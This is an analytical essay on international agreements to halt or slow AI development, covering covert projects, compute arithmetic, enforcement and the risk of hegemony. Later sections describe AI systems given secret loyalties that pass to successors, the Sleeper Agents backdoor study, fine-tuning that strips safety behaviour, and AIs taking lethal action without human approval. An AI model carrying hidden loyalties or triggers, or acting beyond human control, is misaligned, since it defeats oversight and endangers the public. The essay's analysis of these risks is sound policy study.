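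The author said that the AI Futures Project had a model for situations like this but didn't think the answer was obvious either way.

### A halt that keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues' agreement, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would halt frontier development without dismantling the chip industry. People could keep using existing AI in monitored facilities. The agreement would cap new training runs at 10^24 operations, which would rule out repeating the run behind DeepSeek-R1 (about four times that amount) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about five times).

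A covert project with 100,000 H100s, each doing 10^15 operations a second, could pass this ceiling in less than three hours and reach more than 800 times the ceiling in 100 days. Protection against a project of that size therefore depends on finding its chips, not on the ceiling, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on tracing existing chips as well as new ones. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored would need about two years to reach the ceiling.

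Better algorithms would weaken even this limit. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by two thirds every year, after four years those 16 chips would need about nine days to match a run at the original ceiling. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

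They would therefore ban research that advances general AI, while allowing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Another benefit of the ban is that a covert project would have much less new research to copy. The project could still use everything already published, so its catch-up time would be between the 20 and 72 months calculated earlier.

Scher and colleagues thus rely on a coalition led by the United States and China, rather than a leading AI project, to contain a covert one. The coalition would impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden work. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could add others, and both would keep their own means of checking compliance. The coalition would have to include almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught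 up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues accept that a member government's covert project could defeat the agreement. Leaders might then have to weigh the risk that such a project would build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Scher and colleagues also considered decommissioning the chips and factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that verification and political will can stop a breakout. This optimism is hard to share fully, because past governments responded slowly to treaty violations. Starting early would help, since Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet.

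### When the permitted project is the danger

A sanctioned project that keeps advancing may itself build dangerous AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his greatest concern about Plan A was that regulators would approve something dangerous, and that anyone really afraid of this should choose Plan S. The interview's summary puts his estimate of the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

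The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry described how regulating algorithms might fail. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a harmless-looking paper, and its AI seems to get subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because of an unrelated environmental dispute. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Months later, a report links the method to signs that the AIs may be scheming. No single step looks worth a diplomatic crisis. The reader expected such regulation to slow algorithmic progress by no more than half and thought governments could control chips and factories much more competently.

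Plan A's publication rule can't slow algorithmic progress enough by itself. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one person reported that Romeo Dean, a Plan A co-author, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. A commenter there doubted that such a slowdown was possible at all, arguing that millions of AIs at the level of top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040.

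The argument for advancing is that more capable AIs could also do safety research. Kokotajlo thinks that ten years of work by humans alone probably wouldn't make superintelligence safe. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast, could do so in a few years. If a halt froze AI well below that level, this help wouldn't be available.

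Scher and colleagues reply that early AIs might be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and that AIs clever enough to solve the problem are more dangerous to create. Nate Soares of MIRI also expects people working with AIs to settle on wrong answers. But Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Soares doesn't think attempting Plan A would necessarily be fatal. If governments were unusually competent and lucky, the warning signs might lead them to switch to Plan S.

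Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a government starts a covert project during a halt, a 30 percent chance that nobody discovers it, and a 75 percent chance that an undiscovered project ends in catastrophe. The risk from covert projects is then about 7 percent, less than half of Kokotajlo's 15 percent for Plan A. But an 11 percent chance that the halt collapses into a race, also with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, would bring the total to about 15 percent. A halt also only postpones the risk of building superintelligence. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that how long a halt lasts may matter more than whether somebody cheats in secret.

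### Dry tinder

Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that it probably wouldn't last, and that AI development would then resume at full speed. Tom Davidson thinks a collapse could be worse under Plan A. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with flammable structures. Plan A restrains software while companies keep building data centers, so anyone who breaks the agreement has far more compute to race with than anyone had at the start.

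Davidson calculates that the world's compute will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If a halt collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If the halt collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and could take less than a day.

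In the earlier notation, a fivefold gain from ten times the compute means an α of about 0.7. The same α determines how slowly a covert project works, so the two dangers are linked:

| α | How much slower research is with 1/200 of the compute | A one-year explosion with 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 0.5 | 14 times | 5 weeks | 4 days |
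| 0.7 | 41 times | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

If α is high, a covert project with few chips is far behind, but a collapse gives almost no warning. A low α makes a collapse slower but puts the covert project much closer. Supporters of Plan A can't consistently assume a high α when judging the danger from a covert project and a low one when judging the danger from a collapse.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more compute can't speed up every part of the work. If researchers need to wait a week for an experiment's result, extra chips don't shorten the wait. If such waiting made up a tenth of the year's work, the explosion would take at least five weeks, regardless of compute. This makes Davidson's shortest figures doubtful, but five weeks is still very little time for governments that have taken years to respond to treaty violations.

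The stored danger also includes software. Under Plan A, an international consortium decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden ones at once. By then, many more companies and countries would have enough compute to do the same.

### Would anyone destroy the data centers?

Plan A addresses this problem with mutually assured compute destruction, under which the United States and China can each destroy the data centers the other has built since the agreement. The United States might put its data centers in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a coded message.

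Davidson doubts that governments would carry out this mutual destruction. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would deter a country from punishing a violator, because the country would lose its own data centers too. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots so that the violator couldn't quickly rebuild, and by the late 2030s that could mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because it would fall further behind the United States. Plan A gives China 20 percent of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States 35 percent. After the destruction, only stored older chips would remain, and the United States would have ten times as many of them as China.

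Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

Kokotajlo replied in his interview that destruction ought to be expensive, so that governments wouldn't threaten it over a tariff but would do it if they expected a rival to gain total control or lose control of its AI. If they weren't that frightened, he argued, the risk was probably lower, and the world would still have had several years to prepare. This reply assumes that governments judge the danger correctly, yet he worries most that they will misjudge it. He better answers Davidson's concern about slow detection, because under Plan A the lawful data centers would publish their research logs as the work happened. But those logs wouldn't reveal work at a hidden site.

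### Holding back chips instead

Davidson leans toward the opposite design, in which governments ban new data centers and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If that agreement collapsed, anyone who wanted to race would first have to build the data centers. Governments could also change their minds more easily, since adding chips later is simpler than persuading people to destroy them.

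The AI Futures Project's discussion includes a similar proposal called Plan A*. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had worked on the scenario and wanted to restrict the supply of compute so that scarcity would slow algorithmic progress. The staff member thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centers.

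He still had reasons to prefer more chips. Algorithms are hard to take back, and new kinds of AI could make existing safety methods useless. Extra compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs. If a safe method needed ten times the compute, a growing supply could provide that in a year or two, while using the method with a fixed supply would make everything ten times slower.

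The main problem with Davidson's design, for the argument from a lead, is that software leaks. Under Plan A, the lawful projects' compute advantage keeps growing, but with a fixed stock of chips, a covert project that starts with 1/200 of the research compute keeps roughly that share as long as its chips last. Its algorithms also improve whenever the lawful ones do. If the compute needed halved each year, the covert project could be only about eight years behind, by the earlier arithmetic. Forethought's post suggests better security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software designed for hardware that covert projects don't have. These measures could lengthen the delay, but they conflict with publishing everything.

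### Which design is safer?

The table compares the four designs. The entries are the author's judgements from the evidence above.

| Design | Danger from a covert project | Danger from permitted work | Danger if the agreement collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: more chips, restrained software | Low at first if α is high, but there is a great deal to copy and seize | High, because permitted AI reaches expert level and later becomes superintelligent | Very high unless governments destroy the new compute |
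| MIRI's halt, with chips kept | Depends on finding hidden chips and stopping research | Low while the limits hold | High if the stock of chips has kept growing |
| Halt with the chip industry dismantled | Slow and short of hardware, but no lawful AI keeps pace with it | Very low until development resumes | Lowest for the first 10 to 20 years |
| Slow software growth, no new chips | Higher, because methods leak and the compute advantage doesn't grow | High, especially if new kinds of AI are hard to understand | Lower than under Plan A, because a race needs new data centers |

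A leader that keeps advancing is clearly safer than a halted one only in the first column, and only if it doesn't give its progress away. The value of that advantage depends on how much extra compute speeds up AI research and whether small teams can find important algorithms without large experiments. Nobody has established either yet, though researchers could measure both. If small teams can find such algorithms, counting chips does much less to protect a halt, and Plan A's growing stock of compute also gives less protection.

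Kokotajlo points out that anyone who expects a covert project to reach superintelligence in two years with very few chips should expect today's leading companies to reach it in a few months. Fear of small covert projects is therefore a reason to act sooner, whichever design governments choose. It is a reason to let the leader go faster only if AI can make superintelligence safe before the leader builds it.

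Davidson adds that the answer depends on how dangerous AI is without an agreement. If catastrophe were already 99 percent likely, a faster race after an agreement collapsed could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A's extra chips could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

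## Does enforcement by superior AI make the regime a hegemon?

A hegemon is a single power that can enforce rules on everyone else while nobody can enforce them on it. Whichever design governments choose, somebody must be able to stop a country that breaks the rules. If superior AI provides that ability, whoever controls the AI may be able to ignore the rules.

The word "hegemon" originally meant the leader of a Greek alliance, and one such alliance shows how a leader can turn into a ruler. In 478 BC, Athens and many other cities formed a league against Persia. Some members supplied ships, but most came to prefer paying money, which Athens spent on its own fleet. When Naxos tried to leave, Athens besieged the island and forced it back in. The historian Thucydides blamed the allies, because they had paid for the fleet that they then couldn't resist.

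### Four strengths of enforcement

A regime called international could resemble the Greek league in its first years or in its last. To judge which, we can ask whether members can check what the enforcer does, refuse it, and leave. The table applies these tests to four ways of using AI, from the mildest to the strongest. The entries are judgements.

| Use of AI | Can members check the enforcer? | Can they refuse? | Can they leave? |
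|---|---|---|---|
| Helping inspectors read data that members share | Yes, if they can run the same AI on the same data | Yes, by withholding data and accepting the consequences | Yes |
| Spying without consent | Rarely, since they don't know what the enforcer has collected | Only by improving their own security | They can leave the agreement, but the spying continues |
| Sabotage | Often not, since the victim may not know who did it | Only by defending themselves or threatening to retaliate | Leaving may provoke an attack |
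| Disarming any state | Only if they control part of the system | No | No |

Governments that start by reading shared data can move on to spying without announcing it. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence agencies had used the work of UN arms inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the UN's knowledge. The UN replaced the inspection body later that year. If one country supplied an AI inspector that the others couldn't examine, they would have reason to suspect that it was also being used to spy.

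Spying doesn't by itself make a regime a hegemon. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other with satellites, and their treaties forbade interfering with them. Each side could tolerate being watched partly because it could watch the other. A large lead in AI might let one member read everyone's messages while keeping its own secret. That member would learn about trade negotiations and politicians' private lives as well as hidden chips. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring often has to reveal so much that it threatens the monitored country's security.

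Members could insist on voting before each act of sabotage, but they would also need to detect any operation the leader carried out without a vote. That would be difficult because covert sabotage is designed to look like an ordinary fault.

Bernard Baruch wanted a treaty to abolish the veto over punishments for violating atomic controls. An AI that could disarm any state would abolish that veto in practice. If James Fearon is right that no lead in AI would safely overcome a nuclear arsenal, nuclear-armed members could still resist enforcement, but most countries have no nuclear weapons. The regime could therefore be a hegemon over countries like Brazil even if it remained a partnership for nuclear powers like China.

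### Who is free to leave?

A regime that anyone could leave wouldn't provide much safety, because a government could withdraw and then build dangerous AI openly. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. An effective AI agreement would probably have to forbid withdrawal and bind countries that had never joined.

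Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, accepts this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wants an international treaty that would gather specialised AI chips in a limited number of supervised data centers. If North Korea built an unmonitored one, he would have diplomats warn the country to shut it down or see it destroyed with conventional weapons. He argues that lawful force differs from banditry because it comes from a few known sources whose rules anyone can learn, so people can predict and avoid it.

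Secret sabotage fits this standard poorly, since a government can't learn the rules behind operations that nobody admits to. Even predictable force can serve a hegemon. Yudkowsky himself points out that a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest may know the rules well.

Whether the regime is a hegemon therefore depends mostly on whether the enforcer can leave it. If the United States and China can each stop the other's forbidden projects, both are bound by the rules they enforce. If only the United States can do so, it can force China to comply, while nothing but its own promise keeps it in the regime.

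### Bostrom's case for global policing

A regime that could stop every covert AI project would have some of the powers of what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order. A singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its world. Those powers wouldn't by themselves make the regime a hegemon, because a singleton could be a dictatorship, an AI, a democratic world government, or even an effectively enforced moral code. The regime would be a hegemon only if nobody could hold those who ran it to its rules.

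In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason to want such powers. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Making a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large factories. If anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, somebody among billions of people would do it.

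Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless certain conditions change. At present, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from doing what the law forbids, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few people would use almost any weapon. His main remedies are preventive policing that almost nobody can evade and effective global governance.

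Bostrom illustrates how far this might go with a device that everyone wears around the neck. It has cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He warns that a tyrant could use such a system. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing, but other reasons might outweigh it.

The economist Bryan Caplan gives one of those other reasons in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argues that a totalitarian world government would be unusually durable, because it would have no foreign rivals and its people would have no freer countries to compare it with. An enforcement system that prevents a catastrophe could therefore also make totalitarian rule permanent.

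How much policing an AI agreement needs depends on the size of the smallest dangerous project. If that project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors can concentrate on chip factories and large buyers. If the number halved every year, it would fall to about 100 after ten years and to a single chip after 17, and inspectors would have to watch universities and eventually homes. Bostrom's argument is a weak reason for watching everyone today, but it supports Scott Alexander's view that an agreement should have served its purpose within a few decades.

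### Should one project stop all the others?

Yudkowsky's earlier argument relied on an advanced AI instead of a treaty. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he supposed that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. A leader that built a safe AI and did nothing more would therefore only postpone the danger. It would have to use that AI to perform a "pivotal act", a large action that prevents everyone else from building an AI that kills humanity.

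His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and that it slightly overstates the power needed. But he insists that stopping every rival would take a dangerously powerful AI. A weaker one couldn't do it, and if people could do it without a powerful AI, they could do it now.

If he is right, the argument from a lead has a problem that a larger lead doesn't solve. To neutralize every rival, the leader needs an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it malfunctions. The leader also can't rehearse the pivotal act a thousand times, because other people would notice the failures.

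Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, agreed that advanced AI could cause extinction and that somebody would eventually build an unsafe one if the world let every project continue. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he denied that the leading developer should therefore shut down the others by force. He argued that before the developer had an AI powerful enough to do this, it would probably have earlier AIs with surprising abilities. It could show these abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then help regulate AI.

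Critch also thought that the intention would do harm long before anyone acted on it. The developer would have to hire people who accepted a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world, so other institutions would stop cooperating. Colleagues would suspect one another of disloyalty. If the team succeeded, it would feel pressure to use its AI before rivals could defend themselves. Departing staff would tell competitors about the plan, who would then race harder and take more risks.

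Critch offers these as predictions, without measurements. They are plausible for a company and probably more so for a government project, since foreign governments that feel threatened can respond with weapons. A sanctioned project with a standing plan to disable every rival might provoke some of the covert projects it was meant to stop.

He wants humanity to be able to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests achieving the same change through many acts by many people and institutions. This is harder to coordinate, but he thinks it may require less extreme risk-taking.

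A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical power would need nobody's consent, and someone with unlimited political power would need no advanced AI. The trade-off fits international enforcement well, since a regime that most governments support can enforce its rules with shared data and ordinary sanctions, while a leader with few supporters has to rely on spying and sabotage.

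Yudkowsky's later proposal relies much more on political ability, since it would use supervised data centers and conventional airstrikes. But reaching agreement takes time. If a reckless developer is only six months behind, Critch's approach requires outsiders to believe the demonstrations and act on them much faster than governments usually negotiate treaties.

### Power inside the leading project

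Critch worries about what people in the leading project would do to outsiders. Katzke and Futerman add that those people might take over their own country. An AI that could defeat foreign armies could defeat the army at home, so its controllers would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with such an AI, or how courts could enforce rulings against the agency. Foreign members of a sanctioned project would depend on the same few people and could not vote in the country where the project is based.

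Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could replace them. A head of government might fill the armed forces and the civil service with AI systems trained to obey only one person.

Developers could also give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve everyone but acted for a hidden master when it had the opportunity. If the AI helped design its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Even without a secret loyalty, a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to do the work of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers before anyone else knew what it could do.

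Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour is hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers had inserted it deliberately, and the experiment doesn't show that inspectors with complete training records would have missed it. But in a joint project, engineers from several governments would have both the opportunity and a reason to insert a secret loyalty.

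Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits of AI systems for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for several independent institutions. These measures would also protect foreign members, as long as some of the auditors worked for those members.

A leading project also gives rivals reasons to attack it. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals who can spy on the project can steal enough to keep up, but that secrecy tight enough to stop them may lead them to attack. The project would be reasonably safe from attack only if its rivals didn't understand its purpose, didn't know how far it had got, or thought they could win the race. None of these conditions would hold for a sanctioned project that openly relies on a large lead, so such a project would need its strongest potential rivals as partners.

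Katzke and Futerman think such a partnership would need little force to hold it together. They model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race 1. Racing alone is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is at least as good as racing when

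10p ≥ 2p + 1(1 − p)

so p has to be only about 11 percent. Verification could be very imperfect and still be enough.

But this result depends on the low value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman justify it partly by arguing that the winner would lose its democracy, but the people who expect to control the AI may not see that as a loss. If they valued winning alone at 12, they would race even if they were certain the other country would hold back. Gan's payoffs also assume that a successful breakout is worth more than mutual restraint, which is why his countries need monitoring and a credible response.

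### Owning the project together

Several safeguards could keep the enforcer under control. A hard test for each is whether it would restrain a dominant member that hosts most of the data centers and whose companies design most of the chips. Such a member might break any promise it could break alone.

Even if every member owned a share of the project and had a vote on how to use it, the dominant member could occupy the buildings and run the machines with its own engineers. The others would then own shares in something they couldn't reach, much as the Greek allies had paid for ships that Athens controlled. Spreading the data centers among several countries, as the American consultants proposed for nuclear plants in 1946, would help. The other countries would also need people who could run them and a supply of chips that the dominant member couldn't cut off.

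Plan A relies more on transparency, with each government regulating its own companies in full view of the others. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) reports Plan A's forecast that about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. Even a member with a strong AI industry would then have serious competitors abroad.

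The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. The post objects that agreements normally exist to limit this sort of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do. Without such a procedure, the stronger country is likely to get its way.

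A Plan A author replied that the arrangement would still be better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better structure if anyone could find one. The critic doubts that one exists, because a rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. For example, if other countries had the deciding vote, both governments might fear being outvoted.

Transparency would let members see that the dominant one was breaking the rules, but they would need some other power to stop it. Under Plan A, that power is the ability of the United States and China to destroy each other's new data centers. The critic warns that a government could use this threat for unrelated purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain from a crisis that destroyed both countries' chips. The threat therefore restrains a dominant member only if that member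 would lose more than its rival.

### Obedience and keys

Another safeguard would be to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Davidson and colleagues recommend this for military AI, and Katzke and Futerman think an AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. This safeguard could make a coup much harder if the plotters had to rely on AI systems that other people had trained and tested.

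A member that controlled the hardware could retrain the AI. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They studied what ordinary customers could do, but a government that held the model's weights wouldn't need the developer's permission. Members might also disagree about which orders were lawful, and an AI that could refuse its operators might do so at the wrong time.

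Members could instead store the AI in encrypted form and split the key so that, for example, any three of five members could unlock it together, while two could learn nothing about the key. Suppose the dominant member wants to misuse the AI, and each of the other four has an independent 10 percent chance of going along. The dominant member would get the two partners it needs about 5 percent of the time. If each of the four would block a justified use 20 percent of the time, the project would be unable to act in about 3 percent of justified cases. Requiring all five members to agree would cut the chance of misuse to 0.01 percent but would block 59 percent of justified uses.

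The members' decisions might not be independent, because a dominant member can threaten or reward the others. If two allies reliably sided with it, the dominant member would effectively have the whole key. Encryption also protects a stored AI better than a running one, because the computers have to decrypt the model to use it and the host's engineers have access to those computers.

A key that stops work is harder for the host to defeat than one that only protects a stored file. Plan A's coded off switches for chips are keys of the first kind, though Alexander says the technology may not be ready in time and governments might have to start with cruder switches. If American companies designed the chips, China would also have to make sure the companies hadn't included a way around its switch.

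Even a perfect key restrains a dominant member only in its use of the systems the key controls. From 1959 to 1963, British crews operated American Thor missiles in England, and a launch needed both a British and an American officer. Britain could therefore block the use of those missiles, but the rest of the American arsenal didn't depend on a British key. Similarly, a key to a joint AI project wouldn't restrain a dominant member's use of systems from its own separate projects.

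### Can enforcement stay limited to AI?

A regime might be less threatening if it had power over AI and nothing else. Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those controls are annoying but haven't created a police state. Plan A's rules wouldn't cover phones or laptops. He thinks AI chips might go from about as regulated as an average industry to among the 5 percent of industries that are most regulated.

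The rules might spread if computers became much more common. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could assemble that many in secret today. If production seemed likely to double, Plan A would cap and tax it or require chips that can't train AI. It would also ban new open-weight models, and Alexander counts that ban as a real loss of freedom.

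The LessWrong critic worries more about who could read what people do with AI. As the critic describes the plan, a promise to keep no records would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of consumer use worldwide. Another 100 million would have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection, so full protection would apply to about one millionth of the total. If most business and politics relied on AI, a government that could read everything passing through the chips could watch almost everything that mattered. The Plan A author answered that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share, and that surveillance might be worse without an agreement.

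Both the critic and Alexander see that a government could keep the controls and drop the protections. Alexander fears that it might ban open-weight models without making companies publish their research. A commenter on the critic's post argued more generally that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar one that leaves power with the people carrying out the plan, and that they have every reason to prefer it.

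Limiting enforcement to AI gives countries less protection as AI becomes more important. A dominant member that could switch off only another country's AI chips might still be able to close that country's banks and hospitals if they depended on those chips. This safeguard works best early on, while countries can manage without the chips.

### When a lead over rivals is also a lead over members

A lead large enough to neutralize a covert project seems large enough to work against the regime's own members too. Members are in some ways easier targets, because they have declared their data centers and may have fitted their chips with off switches, while a covert project has probably done neither. A country that obeyed every rule and had no nuclear weapons could be especially easy to coerce.

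But a regime can have a large lead over covert projects without any member having a large lead over the others. The next table assumes that a covert project has 0.25 percent of the world's compute, as in the covert branch of *AI 2040*, and that research speed follows the square-root rule. In the middle row, the largest member has 35 percent, the share that Plan A would allow the United States by 2040.

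| How members divide the lawful compute | Largest member's research speed compared with the covert project | Compared with all other members together |
|---|---|---|
| One member has 90 percent | 19 times | 3 times |
| The largest member has 35 percent | 12 times | 0.7 times |
| Four members have equal shares | 10 times | 0.6 times |

In every row, the members together would work about 20 times as fast as the covert project. Dividing the compute therefore doesn't reduce the regime's lead as long as its members share their research. It only prevents the largest member from outpacing everyone else.

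This calculation of research speed leaves out several things that matter in a conflict. The other members would have to notice the danger and unite in time. They would need up-to-date copies of the AI and enough of their own experts to improve it. A member with a secret algorithm could also have a larger lead than its share of the chips alone would give it.

The central tension is severe when one member controls the chips and the staff, its tools work against almost any target, and the others couldn't rebuild or retaliate before it won. The tension is much weaker when several members can each run the best AI and any of them can stop the rest. Narrow tools also reduce it, because software designed to sabotage one hidden data center can't necessarily disable an army.

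If the great powers shared control, the United States and China could restrain each other and still agree to dominate every other country. Smaller members would have more protection if they held some of the compute and keys, and if the two large powers needed their cooperation to make chips. The Netherlands, for example, has the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

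Shared control also takes time. If a covert project needed six years to catch up, members could examine the evidence and vote on whether to sabotage it. If only two months were left, they would be under pressure to let whichever member could act fastest decide for everyone.
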